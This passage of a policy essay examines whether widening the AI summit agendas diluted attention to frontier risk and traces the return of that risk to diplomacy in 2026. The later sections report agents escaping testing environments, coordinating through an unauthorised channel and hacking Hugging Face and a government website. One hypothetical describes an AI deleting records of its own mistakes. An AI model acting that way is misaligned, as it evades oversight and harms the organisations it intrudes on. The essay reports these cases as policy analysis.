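The safety institutes have changed more. Leaders at the Seoul summit declared a "shared ambition" to build an international network of these institutes, and the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) credits the United States with promoting the network and testing frontier models jointly with other countries.

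Governments then began dropping the word "safety" from the names of these bodies. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June, the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

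Britain's change of task gave frontier risk a larger share of the institute's work. Ministers said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A count of words alone would miss this and record three more losses for frontier risk.

The British institute also kept working on the Seoul commitments. In March 2025 it posted a guide to writing a safety framework on its website. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, covers how a company should identify risks, reduce them and decide who is responsible. The guide offered more practical help than anything in the Paris statement a month earlier.

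The American change is harder to judge. The new centre still tests whether models can help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. But the government also made it the main contact for industry and asked it to assess foreign models and guard against burdensome regulation abroad. One office can do all of this, but it may find it awkward to be both a company's main contact in government and its sternest critic. The Future of Life Institute still treats both the British and the American bodies as places where developers should report serious incidents.

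The network's new name describes a narrower job than the old one did. The change may help, because governments need measurement and evaluation to set thresholds. But the network has no power to act on its results, however accurate they are.

### A UN panel with seven subjects

The UN's scientific panel is a good test of whether a broad mandate must displace frontier risk. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, from July 2026, covers seven domains. One includes science, health, education and agriculture, another covers the economy, and others cover human rights, culture and child safety. Frontier risk fits best under security, though it also bears on the domains on technical progress and on managing AI.

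New Delhi also had seven themes, and its declaration does not mention risk. Yet the panel's members, who come from all five UN regional groups, made the weakness of current safeguards their central warning. They added that policymakers need scientific evidence before acting, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear.

The two texts probably differ because of who wrote them. The panel's members are independent scientists and experts, who can put a warning first if they think the evidence justifies it. A summit declaration needs the agreement of dozens of governments, any of which can object to a sentence. If so, the number of subjects matters less than whether the writers must negotiate each line.

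The comparison has two limits. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa and also leads the International AI Safety Report, so the two bodies' warnings are not fully independent. The warning also covers more than frontier risk, since weak safeguards can harm a child using a chatbot as well as a city facing an engineered epidemic.

The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, produced another broad study that kept a clear place for severe dangers. Its chapter on safety includes a part on preventing major global risks, and inclusion has a separate chapter. One of the study's two leaders was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had argued after Paris that mixing frontier risk with other subjects weakens work on all of them. He evidently thought that one document could sometimes cover both. The contributors included staff of MiniMax, which had signed the Seoul commitments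 but published no framework.

The UN panel's warning had little visible effect on the governments the panel advises, since frontier risk was missing from the areas of agreement at the July Dialogue. A broad scientific body may keep attention on the subject, but it cannot make diplomats negotiate about it. The panel's next annual report will go to the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### Share, amount and results

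The share of the declarations devoted to frontier risk fell to almost nothing by February 2026, with most of the drop coming between the Seoul and Paris summits. But Britain's institute gave frontier risk a larger share of its work by dropping other subjects, and the UN panel made a closely related warning its main message.

The total amount of work on frontier risk almost certainly grew. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, two months before Bletchley, and by the end of 2025, 12 companies had published one. Over the same period, governments set up the institutes and their network, the international report reached a second edition, and the UN created its panel. The time ministers spent on frontier risk may not have grown. There are no comparable figures for it, but the declarations suggest that ministers gave their time to other topics.

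The record is weakest on results. Companies have published far more than they had in 2023, and California law now requires some of what they once promised voluntarily. But four leading developers have loosened their promises to stop, and governments have produced no shared thresholds.

Widening is a plausible cause of the second failure, because the Paris organisers filled their programme with other subjects and left no place for proposals that were due that month. So is the change of American government three weeks earlier, and the declarations are not enough to establish which mattered more. Competition is a more likely explanation for the companies' retreat, since some companies' new conditions depend on what their competitors do. Persistent questions at a summit might have made that retreat more embarrassing. Anthropic published its change in the same month that governments met in New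 Delhi, and their declaration did not mention it.

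## Whether attention to one AI issue comes at the expense of another

Frontier risk disappeared from the summit declarations as other subjects came in, but the new subjects may not have pushed it out. They could have done so only if attention is limited, so that time or concern given to farming, for example, is taken away from dangerous models. Researchers have studied whether attention is limited in this way among the public and in governments, though mostly with subjects other than AI. They have found that people can worry about several things at once, but that time and public discussion are much more limited.

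### Experiments on concern about AI

The best-known claim about distraction in AI is that talk of existential risk draws attention from present harms, which is the reverse of the dilution argument. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) asked in reply why people should not care about both, and about the connections between them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) broke the distraction argument into steps. One step is that talk of existential risk increased hype and investment in AI, which then drew attention from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that the investment made people more worried about existential risk.

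Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on 10,800 people in three online experiments. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all on one of three topics: existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and job losses, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

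Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows the difference in ratings between people who read the existential headlines and the control group. The adjusted P-value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Without it, about three effects would appear significant at the 5% level by chance even if none of the effects were real.

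| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
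| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only one of the seven results for immediate harms is negative, a fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment. It narrowly misses statistical significance at the 5% level, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The third experiment's figures imply a 95% range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall of 0.42 looks unlikely. However, people in the third experiment rated every statement, rather than one from each category as in the second, and this may have reminded them of harms they had stopped thinking about.

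In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further, taking the experiments to show that the claim that long-term risks distract from present ones was untrue. That is too strong, because the experiments measured concern just after people had read a few headlines. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says more cautiously that the result is evidence against a simple version of distraction in individuals but does not settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

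The experiments are also a weak test of dilution at summits. Dilution would mean that talk of jobs and public services reduces attention to frontier risk, but Hoes and Gilardi's article reports only the effects of headlines about existential risk. Their public data could help to study the effect in the other direction, since one group read about immediate harms and then rated existential risks.

The experiments tested whether concern about existential harms could displace concern about immediate ones, which participants thought more likely. At a summit with seven themes, the worry is the reverse, that subjects most people already care about will displace one that fewer of them do. That effect might well be larger. The participants were also members of the public recruited through a survey website. A diplomat with instructions from a ministry might become more worried about engineered viruses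 and still spend the session negotiating a paragraph on skills.

Discussing present harms may also attract people who would otherwise ignore AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that messages about nearby harms, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health, raise concern more. A wider agenda could therefore increase total public interest in AI governance, but the people it attracts may never take an interest in frontier risk.

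### Worry and attention during Covid-19

Climate researchers have studied competition between threats for longer. The "finite pool of worry" is the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. Studies after the 2008 recession seemed to support it, finding that people had become more doubtful that climate change was real or serious.

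Covid-19 was a much harsher test, but worry about climate change mostly persisted. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, their view of how serious climate change was did not change significantly. The fourth, the perceived threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. After three months of lockdown, 55% thought climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future, against 33% for Covid-19.

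But people talked about the climate much less. Evensen and colleagues also looked at about 124 million British tweets. The share containing "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the following months, while "covid" appeared in 1.5%. If pandemic tweets had displaced all other subjects evenly, climate's share would barely have changed. Even if a fifth of all tweets had been about the pandemic in some way, an even loss would have left climate at about 0.116%. Perhaps serious subjects compete mainly with each other, in which case jobs and welfare could take more time from frontier risk than they would if all subjects lost time evenly. But lockdowns may also explain part of the fall, because they stopped the street protests that had given people a reason to tweet about the climate.

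A topic's share of posts can fall simply because people are posting more about something else. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) checked for this in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, using American Facebook data. Links about climate change fell from 0.25% to 0.05% of everything people shared on a typical day. The number of climate links also fell, so the pandemic, or something that came with it, reduced attention to climate change in absolute terms. Attention recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires.

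Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured both worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As people paid more attention to Covid-19, they paid less to climate change, but they did not worry about it less. Weber co-wrote the study, so this was partly evidence against her own hypothesis. An early poster from the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), reported that people who became more worried about Covid-19 tended to become more worried about climate change too. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, however, calls the evidence mixed and cites research in which worry about the climate fell during armed conflicts.

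The results on attention matter more to the argument about summits than the results on worry. Ministers who remain privately anxious about loss of control do little for frontier risk if they spend the summit on other subjects. Hoes and Gilardi therefore offer only limited reassurance, since a survey that asks about bias has already directed people's attention to it. But a few extra sessions on agriculture probably divert much less attention than a pandemic that shut schools and filled hospitals did.

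### Why attention is scarcer in institutions

A minister who worries about two issues still can't attend meetings on both at the same time. Lewallen (2024), in *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, calls the change that comes before a decision a "serial shift". Committees and offices can work on many issues in parallel, but an institution has to take up one issue at a time to make a decision.

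In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) built a general theory on this difference, using decades of American hearings, laws, budgets and news coverage. They argue that governments usually have too much information, so the hard part is choosing which problems to deal with. Specialists handle most issues most of the time, with little publicity. Major changes need the president, Congress or the courts, which can attend to only a few problems at once. Public health may deteriorate while they deal with taxes, and fixing it later may require large and expensive changes.

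They also argue that the same warning may lead to action when the agenda is quiet but not when it is crowded. This is close to a general form of the dilution argument, because it means that adding subjects can weaken the response to a danger even if nobody thinks the danger has become smaller.

But the theory predicts that attention will be diluted only among ministers. The staff of Britain's AI Security Institute can test a model for help with cyberattacks while their ministers discuss crop yields in New Delhi, but they cannot commit other governments to a common threshold for dangerous models. This prediction fits the record since Bletchley fairly well, because technical work on frontier risk grew while the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul never appeared.

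A summit can handle fewer issues than a national government, which works all year. Its leaders meet for a few days, and the officials who prepare it may have other jobs. Suppose a small foreign ministry assigns three officials to a summit for 20 working days each. Split evenly across seven subjects, those 60 days leave fewer than nine for each. A large government can send a separate team for every subject. A crowded agenda is therefore hardest on the small delegations that a wider agenda is supposed to bring in, unless they ignore most of it. If they do, a country that builds no frontier models may well ignore frontier risk first.

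Issues also have to share space in the single declaration that summits tend to end with, but that space is less scarce than ministers' time. The Seoul ministers' statement was more than twice as long as the Paris one, so the Paris negotiators had room to add a paragraph on frontier risk. Negotiators may still run out of time to agree on a longer text.

The Seoul summit also comes closest to testing what happens when subjects are added but the membership stays the same. According to Velasco and colleagues, it had the same 28 participants as Bletchley. The ministers' detailed text on frontier risk suggests that a small meeting can take on two more subjects without neglecting the first, though having Britain as co-chair probably helped.

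### Thirty-six years of European summits

The European Council, where the leaders of the EU's member states meet, has a much longer record than the AI summits. Alexandrova, Carammia and Timmermans studied the written conclusions of its meetings from 1975 to 2010, in work reprinted in Alexandrova Petrova's *Agenda Setting in the European Council* (2014). Their teams sorted about 40,000 statements from 112 documents into 21 topics.

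International affairs (24%), the economy (15%) and the running of the EU itself (11%) took up almost half of the agenda over the whole period. Their combined yearly share ranged from 27% to 77%. Leaders found space for subjects such as energy, the environment and immigration when that share was low, but when it was high they had to fit the smaller subjects into what was left, and sometimes dropped them completely. The three main topics were on the agenda every year, while most of the other 18 were missing from it in several years.

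Bodies of national leaders do crowd some subjects off their agenda, and subjects outside a body's main purpose are most at risk. Frontier risk was the main purpose of the Bletchley summit. By the New Delhi summit it was at most part of one of seven themes, and on this evidence its place was much less secure.

Subjects that disappeared from the European Council's conclusions could remain part of European policy. Leaders could pass them to the European Commission or the responsible ministers, and the three researchers suggest that this might even lead to more work on them. The AI summits have no permanent staff to take on subjects that leaders drop. National safety institutes can continue the testing, but no equivalent body took over the thresholds.

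The European Council also became less likely to drop subjects as it met more often and issued more conclusions each year. Carammia, Princen and Timmermans (2016), in *From Summitry to EU Government*, found that the content of its agenda changed little between 1975 and 2011, but that leaders moved from picking out particular issues towards monitoring issues routinely. The AI summits have stayed closer to picking out particular issues, with each host choosing themes afresh.

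Part of the competition between topics in these figures comes from how the researchers counted. They assigned each statement to exactly one topic and measured each topic as a percentage of the year's total. One topic's share could therefore rise only if another's fell, even in a year when leaders wrote more about both. The researchers acknowledged that the total might grow, noting that leaders could always issue longer conclusions. Leaders did cover more subjects in years when they wrote more.

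### Measuring the spread of an agenda

Political scientists often summarise an agenda with a measure of diversity called Shannon's H:

H = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is each topic's share of the agenda, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding over all the topics. A topic with no share adds nothing. If a meeting has a single topic, *p* is 1, and since ln 1 is 0, H is 0. If it has seven equal topics, each adds −(1/7) ln(1/7), or about 0.278, and H is about 1.95. For a given number of topics, H is highest when the shares are equal.

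With 21 topics, the European Council's diversity score could be at most 3.04. It averaged 2.25 over the 36 years, the same as if attention had been divided equally among nine or ten topics. The trend rose from below 2 to above 2.5. The lowest score, 1.64, came in 1987, when leaders were quarrelling over the budget and gave international affairs less than 1% of their conclusions.

*The Importance of Attention Diversity and How to Measure It* (Boydstun, Bevan and Thomas, 2014) used simulations and three real datasets to compare four common measures of attention diversity. It favored Shannon's H and a version of H that adjusts for the number of possible topics. For AI summits, the unadjusted version makes more sense because the host chooses the number of topics.

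H measures how widely attention is spread, but not which topics receive it. The hypothetical agendas below show why H cannot be used to detect neglect of frontier risk.

| Agenda | Frontier risk's share | H |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier risk alone | 100% | 0 |
| Frontier risk 40%, six other topics 10% each | 40% | 1.75 |
| Farming 40%, frontier risk and five other topics 10% each | 10% | 1.75 |
| Six equal topics, none of them frontier risk | 0% | 1.79 |
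| Seven equal topics, including frontier risk | 14% | 1.95 |

The second and third agendas have the same H, although frontier risk gets four times as much attention in one as in the other. The fourth omits frontier risk and has a higher H than the second. A rise in H between two summits would show that the agenda had widened, which nobody disputes. Testing for dilution also requires frontier risk's share of the agenda and the number of hours spent on it.

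No published study appears to have sorted the sessions of the AI summits by topic. Alanoca and Okolo judge that sessions on solidarity and societal impact were never central at any of the summits, but they do not base this on a count. If they are right, those subjects cannot have taken much time from frontier risk. Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a page on a personal website, counts keywords in the summits' documents, but some of the counts look unreliable. For example, the page says that the New Delhi declaration explicitly embraces open AI resources, yet it records no use of any word beginning with "open".

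Researchers have done this kind of work on other texts. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) combines human reading with software that groups passages by subject to find themes in international AI governance documents. *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) describes earlier studies that used similar software on national AI strategies, including one that compared Chinese, European and American policies. These methods can show what governments wrote but not how long ministers spent on each part, because policy documents do not record that.

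The closest study of what politicians say is *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), which identifies 19,411 speeches about AI in 33 parliaments, 5,317 of them about work. It separates three measures that are often conflated in arguments about dilution: the share of all speeches that are about AI, the share of all speeches that are about AI and work, and the share of AI speeches that are about work. If leaders were talking about AI more often overall, frontier risk could take up a smaller share of AI speeches while taking up a larger share of all speeches.

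### Subjects that serve both concerns

All of these counts treat topics as separate, but some work serves more than one. Suppose a 12-hour meeting spends four hours on frontier risk, four on AI in public services, and four on a system for reporting AI incidents that is needed for both. If each hour gets only one label, frontier risk is counted as having four hours, or eight if the incident session is put under that heading. But the incident session serves both topics, so each has had eight useful hours, 16 in total.

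Incident reporting could help with both everyday harms and frontier risk, because the people who notice a fault often cannot tell how serious it is. A hospital might report that an AI system for booking appointments had deleted records of its own mistakes. The hospital would see this as a problem for patients, while a safety institute reading the same report might want to know whether the underlying model hides its actions elsewhere. One reporting form could serve both, if someone with the right expertise reads it.

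Cyber defence overlaps even more. A clinic that patches its software and keeps offline copies of patient records is safer from criminals whether or not they use a frontier model. A government could pay for this work from a budget for ordinary cybercrime or from one for frontier risk.

Testing programmes for different AI issues overlap mostly in people and equipment. A centre that checks whether a model gives sound medical advice in Swahili and one that checks whether it helps with weapons both need computers, access to the model and staff who can design a fair test. If setting up a centre costs $10 million and each testing programme costs $4 million, two separate centres cost $28 million and a shared one costs $18 million. But the tests differ, and good results on malaria advice are very weak evidence of whether a model would help someone grow a dangerous virus. Specialists who can judge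 the virus risk are scarce.

Present harms may also make catastrophes more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing systems can worsen other existential risks. For instance, false stories spread by AI could make people less willing to believe a health ministry during an epidemic. The paper presents its analysis as a first step and describes possible mechanisms without estimating their likelihood. It therefore supports looking for such links more than funding any particular project.

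The Covid-19 research suggests that overlap affects attention too. In the 2020 poster, Sisco and colleagues reported that as news coverage and tweets about the pandemic increased, those about climate change and terrorism fell, but those about the economy and unemployment rose. The pandemic was putting people out of work, so stories about one often covered the other. By analogy, a summit session on protecting hospitals from cyberattacks could increase attention to frontier risk, while a session on cheaper chips for start-ups would probably just use up time.

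Spisak and colleagues recommend presenting climate change and other crises as connected problems, so that they compete less for attention. Organisers of AI meetings could present AI issues the same way, but a shared label alone would not achieve much. A session on "safe and trusted AI" could spend all its time on biased hiring software and none on frontier risk, and the programme would still seem to cover both.

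## Why frontier risk returned to the agenda in 2026

In February 2026 governments endorsed an AI summit declaration that did not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Seven months later the UN Security Council met to discuss, among other things, humans losing control of frontier AI. The summit series did not meet again that year, so no host had narrowed its agenda. Because frontier risk returned without any change to the summits, their design may not have been the main reason it left the agenda.

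### American policy and the earlier decline

The leading rival explanation is the change of government in Washington three weeks before the Paris summit. Vice President Vance set AI safety aside in his speech there, and a year later American officials used the New Delhi summit to promote exports. Many of the companies that build frontier models are American, so a testing agreement without the United States would have left out many of those models. Other governments may reasonably have decided that such an agreement wasn't worth the effort.

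Competition for investment also drew attention away from frontier risk, because a host that hopes a company will build a data centre has little reason to spend a summit questioning it about biological weapons. Companies and politicians announced investments around the Paris and New Delhi summits, which suggests that such hopes were realistic.

American policy could explain the sudden drop in attention to frontier risk between the Seoul and Paris summits, since the 2024 election fell between them. It is a weaker explanation for the renewed attention in autumn 2026, because the American position on international rules had barely changed. On 21 September, twenty governments published a joint text on frontier risk. The next day, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, as reported in The Straits Times' *AI leaders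 to brief UN*.

American opposition made such texts less useful, but it did not stop other governments from writing them. They could have written one in 2025 too. France gained little by leaving existential risk out of the Paris statement, since the United States refused to sign it anyway. Most governments probably felt no urgent need to write such a text in 2025.

### The models and incidents of spring and summer 2026

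The first shock was about access to advanced models. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reported that Anthropic had developed Mythos, a model for finding software flaws so that defenders could repair them, and that security experts feared it would be equally useful to attackers. On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Chan (2026), in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*, reported that the ban covered non-Americans inside the United States as well as abroad, and that Anthropic had to suspend the models for all customers. The government cited national security but did not specify the concern.

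Governments that had treated frontier models as products to buy saw that another government could cut off their access without notice. This gave them a reason to care about frontier AI, but a government can want reliable access to a dangerous model without acting to reduce the danger.

The incidents of July were closer to what people at Bletchley had worried about. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and then hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, takes this account from the UN's scientific panel. The attack went on for days before Hugging Face raised the alarm, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up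 to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had hacked other organisations during testing, The Straits Times reported in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue told the Security Council that his company had used a Chinese AI model to defend itself because comparable American tools had more restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Safeguards against misuse can therefore also hinder defenders, and anyone drafting common standards will have to deal with this problem.

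In September the warnings came from inside AI companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also asked for slower development.

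Scientists and executives had given warnings of this kind since 2023 without keeping frontier risk in summit declarations, but the break-ins were new. Before the New Delhi summit, Abhishek Singh said that the worst had not come true. None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so his statement still held in July, but by then a loss of control, which had been hypothetical in February, had affected a named victim.

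### The G7 at Evian

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, a few days after the order to Anthropic and before the attack on Hugging Face. They spent most of the summit on the wars in Iran and Ukraine, and discussed AI on the last day at a working lunch with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several smaller companies. The lunch's theme, the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI, included both sides of the argument about widening the agenda.

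The G7 leaders adopted nine statements, which President Macron listed in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026). They covered subjects such as cancer, Ebola, critical minerals and migrant smuggling, but none was devoted to frontier AI. Frontier AI got one paragraph in *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026). There the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, including for jobs, and asked a group of cybersecurity experts to share more information. The paragraph does not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

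Most of the discussion was about access. The leaders considered a "trusted partners" scheme that would let chosen countries or companies use restricted American models, partly to strengthen their cyberdefences. Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment. Altman told the leaders not to cede their responsibilities to "AI labs like mine".

In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) reports that digital subjects made up 47% of the G7's commitments in 2025 and a smaller share at Evian, but considers the Evian digital commitments more substantive. This is one analyst's judgement, and digital subjects include much besides frontier AI, but it is an example of a topic's share of commitments falling while their substance increased.

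Macron also left Evian with a plan for a platform on which democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share information about threats. He said ministers would meet in September to finish the work. This part of the summit led towards the Paris Call despite a crowded agenda and two wars, though the G7's seven members had less to negotiate than 89 governments would have had.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

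On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* alongside the UN General Assembly (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Their stated reason was that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real-world systems without permission.

They made three requests:

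- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation.
- Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and countries in every region should have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

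The third request revives the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul to work on. The signatories did not propose any thresholds, and "explore creating" does not commit anyone to creating an institution. The request still goes further than what governments offered in Paris in 2025 or in New Delhi.

The first signatories were leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, as well as Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Moldova. The United States and China did not sign.

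Britain, South Korea, France and India, which had hosted the four AI summits, were also missing from the first list. France was about to chair a Security Council meeting on the same subject, so its absence was not a sign of indifference, and some of the four may have joined later. Still, Finland and Norway took the initiative on frontier risk without having hosted a summit.

### The Security Council meeting

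Two days later the Security Council held its first meeting focused on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The Council had discussed AI more generally in 2023 and 2024. France called the meeting as that month's Council president. It argued that the Council should discuss frontier AI because the technology makes knowledge about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain.

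The speakers from outside government agreed on much. Yoshua Bengio named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as threats. He asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a common way to report one, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and secure channels for sharing information about vulnerabilities. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted states to have ways to evaluate models and verify compliance.

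The governments agreed on less. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance" and international bodies should share best practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, with equal weight on development and security. Russia's deputy ambassador accepted that humans must control AI but said each state should choose its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave public safety to technology companies and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

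The United States and Russia can each veto a Council resolution, so a binding text along these lines looks very unlikely. But at the meeting, foreign ministers and ambassadors of the main powers heard about frontier risk together, which had not happened at an AI summit since Bletchley.

While the Council met, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website in June and opened non-public files. Albanese had signed the Finnish-Norwegian call two days earlier.

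### The agreement between the United States and China

On 25 September, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. Neither text defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one.

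Xi sounded more worried than Trump. Before the summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that the agreement was one part of an eight-point package that also included a $30 billion reciprocal tariff reduction. The agreement did not need a meeting devoted to AI, let alone to frontier AI. Having only two governments in the talks seems to have mattered more. Two days after rejecting global governance in front of the whole Council, the United States agreed to exchange information with China, the only other country that can build frontier models. This fits Lucia Velasco's argument that an AI superpower would not discuss national security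 with countries far behind it.

The Trump administration still refused international rules, but it now treated the strongest models as a security matter to handle alone or with Beijing. At home, Trump gathered technology executives in September, and they accepted a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety, according to the Romanian Mediafax report *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

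### The Paris Call

The Paris Call of 9 November is the most detailed of the autumn's texts. The version in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has three parts. The first covers a common framework for evaluating models, and in it the signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format so that others can compare them.

The second part concerns responsibility. Developers promised ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They also promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. Governments accepted that the law needs to make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

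The third part covers warnings. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, so that an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous can say so without losing their job. The language on incidents is much weaker. The signatories saw "value" in sharing timely information and in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Bengio had asked for such a mechanism in September.

The promise on outside testing is similarly weak because developers support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and a company that decides for itself when testing is appropriate has committed to little. The French group CeSIA said that the Call lacks teeth, and Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that it contains no shared risk limits. The American treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China,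 Google or Meta.

The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), as published by its host, the Élysée, lists the earlier work it builds on: the G7's Hiroshima Process, the Seoul commitments, the Evian meeting, the Security Council meeting and the Finnish-Norwegian call. It does not mention the Paris summit of February 2025 or the New Delhi summit. Governments at the Paris summit had commended Bletchley and Seoul, as the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada shows, so leaving out predecessors was not simply French custom. The two broad summits seem to have produced little that a text on frontier models could use.

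### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a common framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. It would include shared approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and help for countries to apply them, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). UN News' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation.

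The summit had safety in its name but a fairly broad agenda. One roundtable covered access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. The Bridgetown Call to Action asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed that countries in a region share pools of AI chips, and urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

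Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said a developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency as "a condition of the sale". Macron suggested that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain access to markets. Each of these proposals would give countries that buy AI some power over those that build it.

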